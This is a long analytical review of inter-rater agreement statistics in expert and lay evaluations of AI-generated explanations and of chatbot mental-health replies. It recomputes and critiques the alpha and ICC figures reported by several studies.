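| Single-rater ICC | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Pairs with identical scores | 32% | 32% |
| Pairs within one point | 78% | 76% |

Chouman and colleagues attribute the low ICC and alpha to consistent differences in strictness between raters with different levels of expertise, not to random noise. They call the 76–78% of scores within one point "strong practical agreement" and the expertise gap "a feature, not a bug".

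#### Agreement within one point

On a 5-point scale, two scores often fall within one point of each other by chance. If two raters chose scores at random, with all five equally likely, 13 of the 25 possible pairs would be within one point, or 52%. If scores of 1 and 5 each had a 10% chance, 2 and 4 each had 20%, and 3 had 40%, then 26% of random pairs would be identical and 40% would be one point apart, for a total of 66%.

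Scores in the Manifestation Unit study cluster around 4, which can further raise the agreement expected by chance. Suppose 1% of the scores were 1s, 6% were 2s, 17% were 3s, 44% were 4s and 32% were 5s. The average would be 4.0, and random pairs would match exactly 33% of the time and fall within one point 78% of the time. This distribution is invented, but its average and share of identical scores are close to the real ones. The raters' 76–78% agreement may therefore reflect only a shared habit of giving 4s and 5s. Chouman and colleagues' values for Fleiss' kappa support this interpretation because they average slightly below zero, which means the raters gave identical scores no more often than chance would produce.

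The within-one rate also changes very little when agreement really changes. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) includes two sets of counselling sessions that several experts scored. In the first, with six sessions, 94% of pairs were within one point but alpha was 0.24, which the study attributes to the sessions' restricted variance. In the second, with 24 sessions from another collection, alpha was more than twice as high, at 0.52, but the within-one rate was only slightly higher, at 97%.

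#### How much the expertise gap explains

Experts gave lower scores than beginners on all seven scales, but the gap is too small to explain the disagreement. For the face generator, 46% of pairs differed by one point and 22% by two or more, so the average squared difference was at least 0.46 + 4 × 0.22, or about 1.3. If three of the nine raters came from each level of expertise, the gaps between levels contributed about 0.10 of that, or at most 7%. For the picture classifier, they contributed at most 12%.

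Differences in strictness may matter more between individuals than between levels of expertise. Leniency differences lower alpha more than they lower the single-rater ICC. In the variance model, the gap between the two values implies that leniency caused about 45% of the disagreement for the face generator and 65% for the classifier. Both estimates are rough, partly because the paper does not specify which distance function its alpha uses. If they are close, Chouman and colleagues are correct that much of the disagreement was steady, and most of that steady disagreement was between people with the same level of expertise.

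They also argue that raters agreed on relative quality, citing Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.26 for the face generator and 0.08 for the classifier. However, the rankings order the seven rating scales, so W measures whether raters agreed in scoring coherence above usefulness, for instance, and not whether they preferred the same explanations. Nine people ranking the scales at random would produce an average W of 0.11, which is higher than the classifier's 0.08.

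#### A feature or a bug

Stricter scores from experts are informative if the experts mark down faulty answers, but little evidence shows whether they did. Chouman and colleagues did not compare the experts' scores with known errors. They describe the experts' standards as internally consistent but report no alpha for experts alone. In an automated check on a separate set of questions, over 94% of answers quoted the stored statistics correctly. Experts still gave the face generator's answers only 3.63 for correctness, compared with 4.29 from beginners. The experts may have noticed faults that the check does not cover, such as a misleading interpretation of a correct number, or they may have been harsh on good answers.

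The gap does matter for the study's claim that its human ratings were above 4.0. That is true of the whole panel, but the experts' averages were 3.76 and 3.75.

### Earlier panels that agreed more

Two studies from 2024 found much higher agreement, at least in part of their data. In the first, Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, tested CoReX, a method that explains an image classifier's decision by highlighting parts of the picture and describing how they are arranged. (It might explain that a picture shows a teapot and not a vase because the spout is to the right of the handle.)

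Four experienced birders and bird experts ranked four kinds of explanation by how well they helped tell species apart. The explanations were highlighted regions, a verbal rule, the two combined, and an official description of the species. The raters tended to rank the combined explanations and the official descriptions highest. Alpha was 0.70 for sparrows, 0.18 for blackbirds and 0.44 overall.

Ranking prevents differences in leniency, a common cause of low agreement, because every expert has to award one first place, one second place and so on. The explanations also differed by design, and the experts had practised on examples beforehand. With rankings of this kind, alpha nearly equals the average rank correlation between pairs of experts, so an alpha of 0.70 means that the experts put the explanations in fairly similar orders.

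But the same four experts, after the same training, agreed far less about blackbirds than about sparrows, so their backgrounds cannot be the whole explanation. The classifier also did no worse on blackbirds. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was about 0.96 on test pictures of blackbirds and between 0.92 and 0.95 on sparrows.

Finzel and colleagues do not explain the difference. The blackbirds may have been too easy to identify. Male red-winged and tricolored blackbirds have a red shoulder patch, which the two species in the contrasting group lack. If pointing to the patch is enough, several of the four explanations may be equally useful, and a forced ranking of them would be partly arbitrary.

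In the second study, *Exploring LLM-Driven Explanations for Quantum Algorithms*, d'Aloisio, Fortunato and colleagues (2024) asked three language models to explain the code of seven quantum algorithms, both with and without the algorithm's name and number of qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits). Three runs of every combination produced 126 explanations. Four software engineers who work on quantum computing scored them from 1 (entirely wrong) to 5 (high quality), without knowing which model had written each one. Alpha for these scores was 0.47. When the models tried to improve an existing description of each algorithm, alpha for the 21 texts they produced was 0.9.

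The range of quality in what the engineers rated is a more likely reason for their agreement than similar backgrounds, since one had worked with quantum computing for less than a year and another for three to four years. TinyLlama, the smallest model, averaged 1.36 without the extra information, while Llama 2 averaged 3.54 with it. Across the six combinations of model and prompt, the averages have a variance of 0.56, nearly three times the 0.2 assumed for the greenhouse panel above. The improved descriptions also varied widely, with median scores of 4.5 for GPT-3.5 and 1.5 for TinyLlama.

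The engineers also saw the code and a one-line description of each algorithm, so they could spot an explanation of the wrong one. d'Aloisio and colleagues considered the agreement positive overall but thought that, with an alpha of 0.47, a more systematic way of assessing quality was needed. The engineers' alpha would probably have been lower if they had scored only Llama 2's better explanations.

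### When experts and lay people judge correctness

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (2025), Feustel, Rach and colleagues tested whether experts and non-experts judge the same competing explanations differently, which none of the panels above shows. Their raters were 9 AI experts and 11 lay people, who read 20 exchanges in which a user asked about an AI system's loan decision or its estimate of diabetes risk. For each exchange, they scored one reply from a fixed template and one from a language model. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha within each group.

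| Score | Experts | Lay raters |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Plausibility | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Usefulness | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Factual correctness | 0.02 | 0.04 |

If anything, these values are too high, because Feustel and colleagues kept only the three raters in each group who agreed most. Technical faults also left many sets incomplete, and only three experts and four lay raters finished all 20 exchanges.

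Feustel and colleagues suggest that the alphas for factual correctness were near zero because the replies were short and paraphrased, and raters had little additional information to check them against. Vague instructions are an unlikely cause, since raters had written guidelines and worked examples. The guidelines told them to treat any information missing from the supplied context as incorrect, however plausible it seemed.

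The two groups' average ratings differed, even though raters agreed poorly on individual replies. Experts gave the template replies an average of 4.54 for factual correctness and the language model's replies 3.82. Lay raters gave them 3.59 and 3.79, a difference that could be due to chance. If these averages are accurate, a mixed panel would favour the language model if fewer than about a fifth of its members were experts, and the template otherwise. The difference among experts was statistically significant, but the test probably overstates the certainty because it treated all of their roughly 250 ratings as independent, even though each expert gave many of them.

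Some of the experts' strictness was clearly justified. One type of explanation used a bar chart to show how much each piece of information had contributed to the prediction. The designers had flipped the chart's axis to help lay users, and the language model sometimes misread the chart. Both groups rated the model's replies about these charts lower for factual correctness than the template's, but the gap was much larger among experts (an average of 2.35 against 4.55) than among lay raters (3.29 against 3.91).

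Experts and lay people disagreed about counterfactual explanations, which describe how the user's data would have to change for the decision to change. The language model sometimes left out an essential condition. Experts again preferred the template, by 4.49 to 3.68, but lay raters tended to prefer the language model, by 3.77 to 3.17. This is better evidence than the Manifestation Unit study offers that strict scores can reflect knowledge, because here the researchers identified the kinds of error involved. It still comes from few people, though. The chart figures, for example, are based on 20 expert ratings of five replies, equivalent to four experts rating every reply.

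The experts also seem to have agreed more when explanations contained more errors. Their alpha for factual correctness was 0.30 for the chart explanations and between −0.20 and −0.06 for the other three types, where most replies scored highly, so there was less difference in quality to detect.

### Expertise, difficulty and the range of quality

| Panel | Raters | Alpha | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
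| Naagarajan and colleagues | 7 specialists from three professions | 0.12 to 0.26 | Apparently one method |
| Chouman and colleagues | 9 per network, beginners to experts | −0.04 to 0.08 | Answers from one system |
| Feustel and colleagues | 3 AI experts | 0.02 to 0.56 | Template and language model |
| Finzel and colleagues | 4 bird experts | 0.18 and 0.70 | Four kinds of explanation, ranked |
| d'Aloisio and colleagues | 4 software engineers | 0.47 and 0.9 | Three models of very different quality |

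Expertise does not reliably improve agreement among raters. In the dialogue study, experts and lay raters had similar alphas on every score except usefulness. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), which studied AI-written research rather than explanations, found a single-rater ICC of −0.15 between two experts on overall quality. Non-experts reached 0.11 on a similar question, but that figure used a different form of the ICC. The two experts differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point advantage the study observed for one type of AI agent over another. The researchers therefore treated the experts' averages as descriptive only.

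Mixed expertise is not enough to explain low agreement either. The bird experts' alpha fell from 0.70 to 0.18 when the same panel rated different material, and the software engineers' alpha ranged from 0.47 to 0.9 as the material changed.

The effect of difficulty is harder to judge, since none of the studies measured it separately. Explanations of quantum algorithms, a hard subject, had the highest alpha in the table. Results are mixed on whether experts agree less on technical judgments than on impressions. Correctness had the lowest alpha in the greenhouse and dialogue studies. But when 20 experts scored 30 illustrated teaching explanations made by AI for *EduIllustrate* (2026), alpha was at least 0.80 for logical coherence and only about 0.30 for visual consistency and layout. *EduIllustrate* attributes the high value to logical gaps being objective.

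The difference may depend more on whether raters can see the fault than on whether the criterion is objective. Objectivity alone can't explain it, because technical correctness is objective too. Raters can see a missing step in a worked solution, but to find the true cause of a heating decision they have to reconstruct a forecast and an optimization problem.

The alphas in the table match the range of quality better than they match expertise, since the two panels that judged the most varied explanations had the highest alphas. The blackbird result is an exception, and the studies also differed in their scales, training and number of raters. To separate the causes, researchers would have to give the same explanations to groups with different expertise, and vary how hard the explanations are to check without changing how much they differ in quality. Feustel and colleagues came closest by giving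 the same replies to two groups, but the replies with the clearest errors also varied most in quality.

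## How the explainability literature has handled disagreement among raters

Naagarajan et al. and Chouman et al. both present low agreement as normal in XAI research and cite earlier work in support. One of the works Naagarajan et al. cite, a survey of how researchers design and evaluate explanations, gives good reasons to expect different users to want different explanations, but it does not analyse agreement among raters.

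### Different users, different measures

Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, reviewed 226 papers from machine learning, data visualization and the study of how people use computers. They divide the users of explanations into three groups:

- AI novices use AI products in daily life but know little or nothing about machine learning. They may want to know how a system works, whether to rely on it, whether it is biased and what it does with their data.
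- Data experts are data scientists and specialists in fields such as medicine or cybersecurity. They use machine learning in their work, generally without knowing the technical details, and want to inspect, compare and adjust models.
- AI experts design the algorithms and the explanation techniques. They want to understand what a model has learned and to debug it.

By these definitions, the greenhouse panel was mixed. Engineers who design controllers resemble AI experts, while psychologists are closer to novices in heating and ventilation.

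The survey also sorts evaluations into five kinds of measure.

| Measure | What it captures | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| Mental model | How well users understand the system | Users predict its outputs or failures |
| Usefulness and satisfaction | What users think of the explanation | Questionnaires and interviews |
| Trust and reliance | Whether users believe and follow the system | Likert ratings, or how often users comply |
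| Task performance | Whether people work better with the system | Success rate and time taken |
| Computational measures | Whether the explanation matches the model | Tests that need no human raters |

Ratings from 1 to 5 fit usefulness and trust best. They suit accuracy less well, because the survey by Mohseni and colleagues mostly leaves correctness to computational tests. It repeats Herman's warning that people prefer simple explanations, so relying on their judgment may reward persuasive explanations over truthful ones. Trust ratings from engineers are also unusual. The survey found that researchers studying tools for data and AI experts seldom measured trust directly and instead looked at whether the experts relied on the tool and kept using it.

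#### A framework with three layers

Mohseni and colleagues arrange the design and evaluation of explainable AI systems in three nested layers. The outer layer is the purpose of the whole system, which researchers test through outcomes such as trust and task performance. The middle layer is the interface, which they test by asking whether users understand the explanations and find them satisfying. The inner layer is the algorithm that generates the explanations, and researchers check whether those explanations match what the model does.

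Design works from the outside in, but evaluation works from the centre out, because a fault at the centre distorts every later result. If an explanation gives the wrong reason for a heating decision, for example, a high trust score shows misplaced trust. User studies can also expose faults closer to the centre. The researchers who wrote the survey worked with colleagues to build a fake-news detector for ordinary readers. By analysing the readers' mental models, they found an imbalance in the training data that had made the model more confident about fake stories than about true ones.

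#### Matching measures to goals

Using one measure for several goals is a common mistake, according to the survey. It suggests asking about each component of trust separately, for example whether the system seems reliable, predictable and safe. A single trust score can also produce disagreement that has little to do with the explanations. Two engineers might agree that a controller is safe but unpredictable, yet rate their trust in it as 4 and 2 because they weigh these qualities differently.

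In one experiment that the survey describes, people who had good first experiences with a system later differed from those who had bad ones in how confident they were that they understood it. Raters who see the same explanations in different orders may therefore disagree just because of the order. Mohseni and colleagues recommend measuring trust repeatedly as users gain experience.

They also advise choosing the baseline carefully. Most studies compare explanations with a version of the system that has none, but people respond well even to empty explanations. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even when the reason conveyed nothing. Other researchers have therefore proposed using meaningless explanations as the baseline.

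Human annotations are another possible ground truth. For instance, people can mark the parts of a picture that show the object, and researchers can check whether the explanation highlights the same parts. But the survey cites evidence that models do not always use the same parts of a picture that people do. Annotators could therefore agree perfectly in giving an explanation low marks even though it is faithful to the model.

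### Checking the precedents

According to Naagarajan and colleagues, this survey found alphas from −0.08 to 0.31 among groups of experts who rated medical AI explanations. The 2020 version doesn't contain that range, any other alpha or any such study. The clinical study it does describe, by Bussone and colleagues, measured trust in a decision-support system with Likert ratings and users' think-aloud comments. The abstract of the journal version, *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2021), describes the same review and framework and does not mention agreement among raters. The range may come from a different paper, but Naagarajan and colleagues cite no other source for it, so it cannot serve as a precedent for their own alphas.

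They also cite Tim Miller's 2019 article *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* for the claim that ratings of explanation quality inherently vary a lot between stakeholders. Mohseni and colleagues summarize Miller's work as a review of how people generate, select and present explanations, and of the cognitive biases and social expectations involved. Such a review gives reasons to expect people to prefer different explanations, but measuring how much their ratings vary requires rating data.

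Both teams cite work by Robert Hoffman and colleagues on measures for XAI, but to support different claims. Naagarajan and colleagues cite a 2019 version of *Metrics for Explainable AI* to support judging a new method mainly by its improvement over existing ones. Chouman and colleagues cite a 2023 paper as a study of explanation satisfaction with similarly low agreement, in which differences due to expertise were to be expected and informative. Neither team quotes an agreement figure from Hoffman. Mohseni and colleagues describe Hoffman's framework as covering the goodness of explanations, satisfaction, understanding, trust, curiosity and performance. That supports measuring these separately, but it does not make low agreement on any of them harmless.

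One of the better precedents is *Visual explanations for polyp detection* (2022), in which doctors assessed two types of explanation for an AI system that looks for polyps, which are growths in the bowel. One coefficient for their overall agreement was 0.049 (95% confidence interval 0.033 to 0.066), which the paper calls poor. The paper also reports an averaged ICC of 0.79, which it calls fair. The two results are compatible because, with twenty doctors for example, an averaged ICC of 0.79 requires a single-rater ICC of only about 0.16.

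The claim that raters of explanations often agree poorly is therefore sound, even though the range attributed to the survey is not. Poor agreement is still a problem despite being common, and researchers differ on what to do about it.

### Disagreement as error

One response is to treat disagreement as a fault in the measurement and improve the instructions. *MedTutor* (2026) describes a system that generates teaching material from medical cases. Two board-certified radiologists rated its output, and their alpha was 0.66 for one model's textbook summaries, 0.49 for the relevance of the papers it retrieved and 0.05 for its multiple-choice questions. The study suggests that the questions may need more detailed rating guidelines.

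More detail would help if the radiologists had different ideas of a good question, but it would do little if alpha was low because the questions were all about equally good. *MedTutor*'s alphas may also not be strictly comparable with those of other studies. *MedTutor* describes calculating the disagreement expected by chance from each radiologist's own distribution of scores, whereas Krippendorff pools all the scores. Using separate distributions, two raters who scored four explanations 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3, 3, 4, 3 would get 0.27 instead of 0, because this method penalizes a constant gap between raters less.

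A stricter version of this response makes agreement a condition for interpreting the ratings at all. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024), in which bird experts ranked explanations, calls its alphas "a precondition to robust interpretation" because they indicate that the ratings did not arise by chance. Yet it also classes everything below 0.67 as low agreement, and only the rankings for sparrows reach that threshold. Ruling out chance is a much weaker requirement than reaching 0.67, and a study that makes agreement a precondition should state which one it requires.

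Treating disagreement as error makes sense when raters judge accuracy, because the reason for a controller's action does not depend on who reads the explanation. Training and worked examples can reduce raters' mistakes, but they don't always. Feustel and colleagues gave raters written guidelines and examples, and alpha for factual correctness was still close to 0.

A stricter rubric can make ratings of usefulness less informative. If the instructions told every rater to reward brevity, engineers and psychologists might agree perfectly, but the researchers would no longer learn that the engineers needed the detail.

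To write a rubric, researchers must also decide which qualities to define, and the field has not agreed on these. At a 2025 Dagstuhl seminar on evaluating explanations, Speith presented *A Review of Taxonomies of XAI Evaluation Methods*, whose early results from 160 publications included nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating XAI. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues also see a lack of consensus on evaluation and point out that XAI serves purposes as different as debugging a model and supporting a decision. A rubric written for one of these purposes may not suit the other.

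### Disagreement as information

When several people label data for machine learning, researchers usually merge their labels into one, often by majority vote, and treat the result as the truth. Federico Cabitza and others instead favour perspectivism, which keeps the separate labels because a minority label may express a legitimate view.

For explanations, this would mean reporting the whole spread of scores. Suppose two methods both average 3 for usefulness, one because every rater gives it a 3 and the other because half give it a 1 and half give it a 5. The second method is excellent for some users despite its mediocre average, and a company that knows who those users are could offer it to them.

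Any low alpha can be excused in this way. The polyp study takes poor agreement to mean that the doctors prefer different types of explanation, but alpha would be just as low if they had no stable preferences and would answer differently the next day. Researchers need further evidence before they can treat disagreement as a difference in perspective. Repeat ratings can show whether each rater is consistent. Interviews can reveal the reasons behind the scores. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), for example, traces disagreement among three psychiatrists to their different clinical frameworks. A difference predicted in advance, such as engineers preferring longer explanations, is also more convincing than one found afterwards in the data.

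Chouman and colleagues recommend that XAI studies report conventional agreement statistics together with the share of scores within one point, and separate the results by expertise. Separating the results is sensible, but the share within one point adds little, since it can be high by chance.

Perspectivism is least convincing for technical correctness, though it still has some merit there. For example, well-informed raters can differ on how many points to deduct from the greenhouse explanation, which gave the right cause but the wrong safety limit. The researchers could avoid much of this disagreement by asking about the cause and the limit separately.

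### Evaluating each audience separately

If different readers need different explanations, researchers can write a version for each audience and test it on that audience alone. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) does this for predictions of diabetes and stroke risk. Its system, XstrAI, starts from SHAP values, which estimate how much each piece of information about a patient raised or lowered a prediction. It stores the prediction, the SHAP values and the rules for describing them in a fixed record, then writes separate accounts for clinicians, patients and data scientists.

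Three language-model agents produce each account. The first plans the order, tone and level of detail, and the second writes the text. The third checks that the text matches the record and suits the reader, and can send it back for revision up to twice. In one stroke case, the draft for the patient listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had made that prediction less likely. The checking agent scored the draft 2 out of 5 and returned it for rewriting.

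Musicco and colleagues compared XstrAI with 11 alternatives, using language models from three families as judges and a survey of clinicians, patients and data scientists. XstrAI's accounts were rated above all the alternatives for clinicians and patients, but simpler systems that used a single prompt naming the audience did better for data scientists. Averaging over all three audiences would have hidden that difference.

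Mixing audiences can also hide agreement. Suppose two engineers both rate a detailed explanation 5 for usefulness and a short one 2, while two psychologists do the reverse. Alpha is 1 within each profession. Across all four raters, the average squared difference is 6 between ratings of the same explanation and 36/7, or about 5.14, between all pairs of ratings, so alpha is 1 − 6/5.14 ≈ −0.17. A study that reported only the combined value would not show that each pair of raters agreed perfectly.

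Real panels rarely divide so neatly, since people in the same group also disagree with one another. Evaluating each group separately would require more raters too. The greenhouse panel had only one mathematician, so agreement among mathematicians could not be measured. With only two psychologists, readers could not tell whether an alpha reflected their profession or just those two people.

XstrAI's fixed record could reduce the number of raters needed by dividing the work between researchers and patients. The facts are the same for every audience, so researchers can check all the accounts against one record. Patients only have to judge whether their version is clear and useful, which they can do without knowing what a SHAP value is. However, matching the record doesn't guarantee that an account is correct, because SHAP values are estimates and can misrepresent the model.

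### How often studies report agreement

Most XAI papers use no human raters, so they have no disagreement to measure. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers and found 253 that mentioned human studies, user experiments or similar terms. Only 128 of these, or 0.7% of the total, included some form of human evaluation. The true share is probably higher, since a search for such terms misses papers that describe their participants in other words. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites an earlier review in which 97% of the papers stated that explanations serve users, but most did not test them in a user study.

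These figures do not show how many of the studies with raters reported agreement. The closest available number is the 18% that Elangovan and colleagues cite for papers with human evaluation, but it dates from 2019 and was not specific to XAI.

In *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues surveyed 42 studies from 2018 to 2023 in which medical professionals evaluated explanations. They recorded details such as the number of participants, the number of cases each one saw, the wording of the questions and whether the researchers tested their results for statistical significance. They did not record agreement among the participants. They did measure their own agreement when they chose which papers to include, and two of them reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 on the first 300 titles and abstracts.

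The survey's findings suggest that many of the studies would be hard to reanalyse. Reports often left out details such as the interface participants used, and few tested for statistical significance, which, according to the survey, led to overly optimistic conclusions. Many studies also evaluated a single explanation technique without a comparison. Some questions were vaguely worded, and studies often asked several questions that served much the same purpose.

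Some medical studies report agreement on decisions rather than on ratings of explanations. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) includes a study that compared trainee doctors' decisions with those of an expert panel. The median kappa rose from 0.7 to 0.8 when the trainees used the system. This agreement is an outcome measure, a sign that the system helped, and does not show whether the doctors would have scored the explanations similarly. Another study in the review showed its annotators four samples twice and compared the two sets of scores to check how attentive the annotators were. Researchers who ask experts to rate explanations could do the same with little extra work.

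Readers also have to check which alpha a study reports. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), about 24 people rated each explanation on five dimensions. Cronbach's alpha across the dimensions was 0.88, so participants who scored an explanation highly on one dimension tended to score it highly on the others. Agreement between participants was low, which the study describes as expected for subjective ratings.

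## Three psychiatrists, a shared rubric and interviews about why they disagreed

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score the same 360 texts and then asked each how they had decided. The texts were chatbot replies to messages about mental health, not explanations of an AI system, so the agreement figures do not apply directly to AI explanations. But the task was similar to the ones above, with experts scoring short AI-written texts from 1 to 5, and the researchers examined the raters' reasons more closely than those studies did.

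### The replies and the rubric

The research team wrote the users' messages, varying how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. In one message about drinking, the user mentions only bad mornings and the looks his wife gives him. In a more direct version, he says how much he drinks. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages.

The psychiatrists scored every reply on eight factors, and the rubric described all five levels of each factor. "Boundaries" covers whether the reply makes the chatbot's limits clear and recommends professional help when the user needs it. "Actionability" covers practical next steps and encouragement. A 5 is the best score on every factor, so a 5 for severity of harm means no foreseeable harm.

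Before rating the replies, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales, scoring practice replies and discussing their differences. They then rated them independently, without knowing which model had written each reply. The interviews came last and took 45 to 60 minutes each.

| Factor | Single-rater ICC | Alpha | Average, rater A | Average, rater B | Average, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
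| Boundaries | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
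| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.147 | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

Agreement was poor on every factor and worst on boundaries, where rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies (92%).

### What the negative alpha means

Four of the alphas are negative, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as systematic disagreement worse than chance. The 95% confidence interval includes zero for three of them. Only the alpha for boundaries is clearly negative, with an interval from −0.244 to −0.160.

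They explain that value by saying that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. This is true of the raw scores, because C's were nearly always lower than A's. But the raters had a weak tendency to favour the same replies, since the ICC for boundaries is positive and its interval, 0.051 to 0.123, excludes zero. If the raters had ranked the replies in opposite orders, the ICC would have been negative too.

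In the variance model, consistent differences in leniency between raters make alpha negative whenever the item variance, Vᵢ, is less than Vᵣ/k, where Vᵣ is the leniency variance and k is the number of raters. The three raters' average scores for boundaries have a variance of 0.82, so Vᵣ/k is about 0.27. An ICC of 0.087 means that Vᵢ is 8.7% of the total variance. For Vᵢ to reach 0.27, the total would have to exceed 3.1, which on a 5-point scale would require mostly 1s and 5s.

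With Vᵢ = 0.10, Vᵣ = 0.82 and a noise variance Vₑ of 0.22, the model reproduces both published values:

ICC = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.82 + 0.22) ≈ 0.09

α = (0.10 − 0.82/3) / (0.10 + 0.82 × 2/3 + 0.22) ≈ −0.20

The values of Vᵢ and Vₑ were chosen to fit, but they are realistic. They imply that each rater's own scores have an average variance of about 0.32, which is between the values the published score distributions suggest for A (about 0.5) and C (about 0.2). On these figures, the steady gap accounts for nearly three quarters of the variance.

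Jafari and colleagues also point out that C gave a 2 for boundaries to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so C's score hardly depended on A's.

Comparing alpha with the single-rater ICC is a quick way to look for such gaps. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how chatbots responded to increasingly delusional users. Alpha ranged from 0.27 to 0.76 across seven outcomes but was always within 0.06 of the ICC. Alpha and the ICC differed most on the outcome where one rater was noticeably more severe than the rest. The difference is much larger, at 0.29, for the psychiatrists' boundaries scores.

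Differences in leniency do not fully explain why alpha is lower than the ICC. On active listening, the psychiatrists' averages were so close that these differences should have lowered alpha by only 0.01 or 0.02, but alpha is 0.09 below the ICC. The choice of distance may explain the rest, since Jafari and colleagues describe alpha as suited to ordinal data, while the variance formula assumes the interval distance.

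### Why the pooled value is higher

The pooled alpha of 0.147 is higher than the alpha for seven of the eight factors, although it is calculated from the same ratings. Pooling treats every combination of reply and factor as a separate item, so differences between factors count as differences between items. For example, all three raters gave higher scores for severity of harm than for boundaries, and this shared pattern raises the pooled alpha.

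Suppose alpha were 0 for both of these factors and the scores on each had a variance of 0.8. The three raters' average scores were 4.33 for harm and 3.16 for boundaries. Pooling the two factors leaves the observed disagreement, Dₒ, at 1.6 but raises the expected disagreement, Dₑ, from 1.6 to about 2.28, because the pool mixes the higher scores for harm with the lower scores for boundaries. Alpha becomes 1 − 1.6/2.28 ≈ 0.30, even though the raters agree no better than chance about which replies are better on either factor.

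The pooled ICC has the same problem. Jafari and colleagues take its value of 0.269 to mean that about 27% of the variance reflects true differences between replies, but some of that 27% comes from differences between factors. The separate values better show how well the psychiatrists could tell good replies from bad ones.

### Three clinical outlooks

In the interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Rater A, a child and adolescent psychiatrist, first asked of each reply, "could this hurt someone?" A reply that avoided harm generally passed, even if it did little to help. Rater B, who treats adults, cared most about empathy and actionability, because a safe but cold reply might lead the user to close the chat and never try again. Rater C, who treats both children and adults, emphasized the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't see.

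These outlooks explain the scores for boundaries well. Psychiatrist C gave high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few did. Psychiatrist A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

The rubric allowed both readings. Level 2 is "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while level 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A reply that recommends a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither level. C apparently scored such replies on the missing disclaimer, and A on the recommendation. If the rubric had asked separate yes-or-no questions about the disclaimer, the recommendation and any diagnosis, they could have agreed on what each reply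 contained even if they disagreed about what it should contain.

The outlooks fit the other factors less well. Jafari and colleagues describe C as the strictest rater, but that is due to C's scores on boundaries and empathy. On the other six factors, B had the lowest average, at 3.82, compared with 4.01 for C and 4.25 for A. High scores on the two harm factors mean less harm under the rubric, so C, who gave high scores there, considered the replies safer than A and B did. Jafari and colleagues instead take those scores as a sign that C saw the replies as more dangerous, which would fit C's outlook.

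Scores for empathy and boundaries were strongly correlated for B (0.90), moderately for A (0.40) and hardly at all for C (0.05), which is another argument that the raters had different outlooks. But a rater who gives nearly every reply the same score for boundaries will show little correlation between the two, whatever their outlook.

The interviews took place after all the scoring, and the researchers searched the transcripts for explanations of disagreements they had already found. A rater can give a sensible explanation afterwards for scores that were partly inconsistent. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that no rater scored the same reply twice, so they could not check for such inconsistency.

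Studies of medical teaching offer evidence gathered while assessors were making their judgments. In *From aggregation to interpretation*, assessors thought aloud while judging students' portfolios. Some read everything, while others relied mainly on the student's self-evaluation or on workplace assessments, and these habits reflected different beliefs about what competence is. *Exploring assessor cognition as a source of score variability* also found that assessors of a practical exam approached the task from different perspectives. Experts bring their own standards to a shared form, but it may be possible to change those standards, and *Exploring assessor cognition* suggests better training as one remedy.

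### Was disagreement worst where the stakes were highest?

Jafari and colleagues report that the raters disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about any other category. They measured disagreement as the average distance of the raters' scores from their mean. If two raters give a 4 and the third gives a 3, that distance is 0.44 points.

| What the reply might wrongly encourage | Average distance |
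|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Self-harm without suicidal intent | 0.566 |
| Delusions | 0.564 |
| Punishing ADHD behaviour | 0.461 |

Their table therefore ranks hallucinations slightly above suicide. The top four categories all concern serious conditions, so the broader claim may still hold, but disagreement didn't rise steadily with severity. It was 0.552 for severe cases, 0.512 for mild ones and 0.497 for moderate ones.

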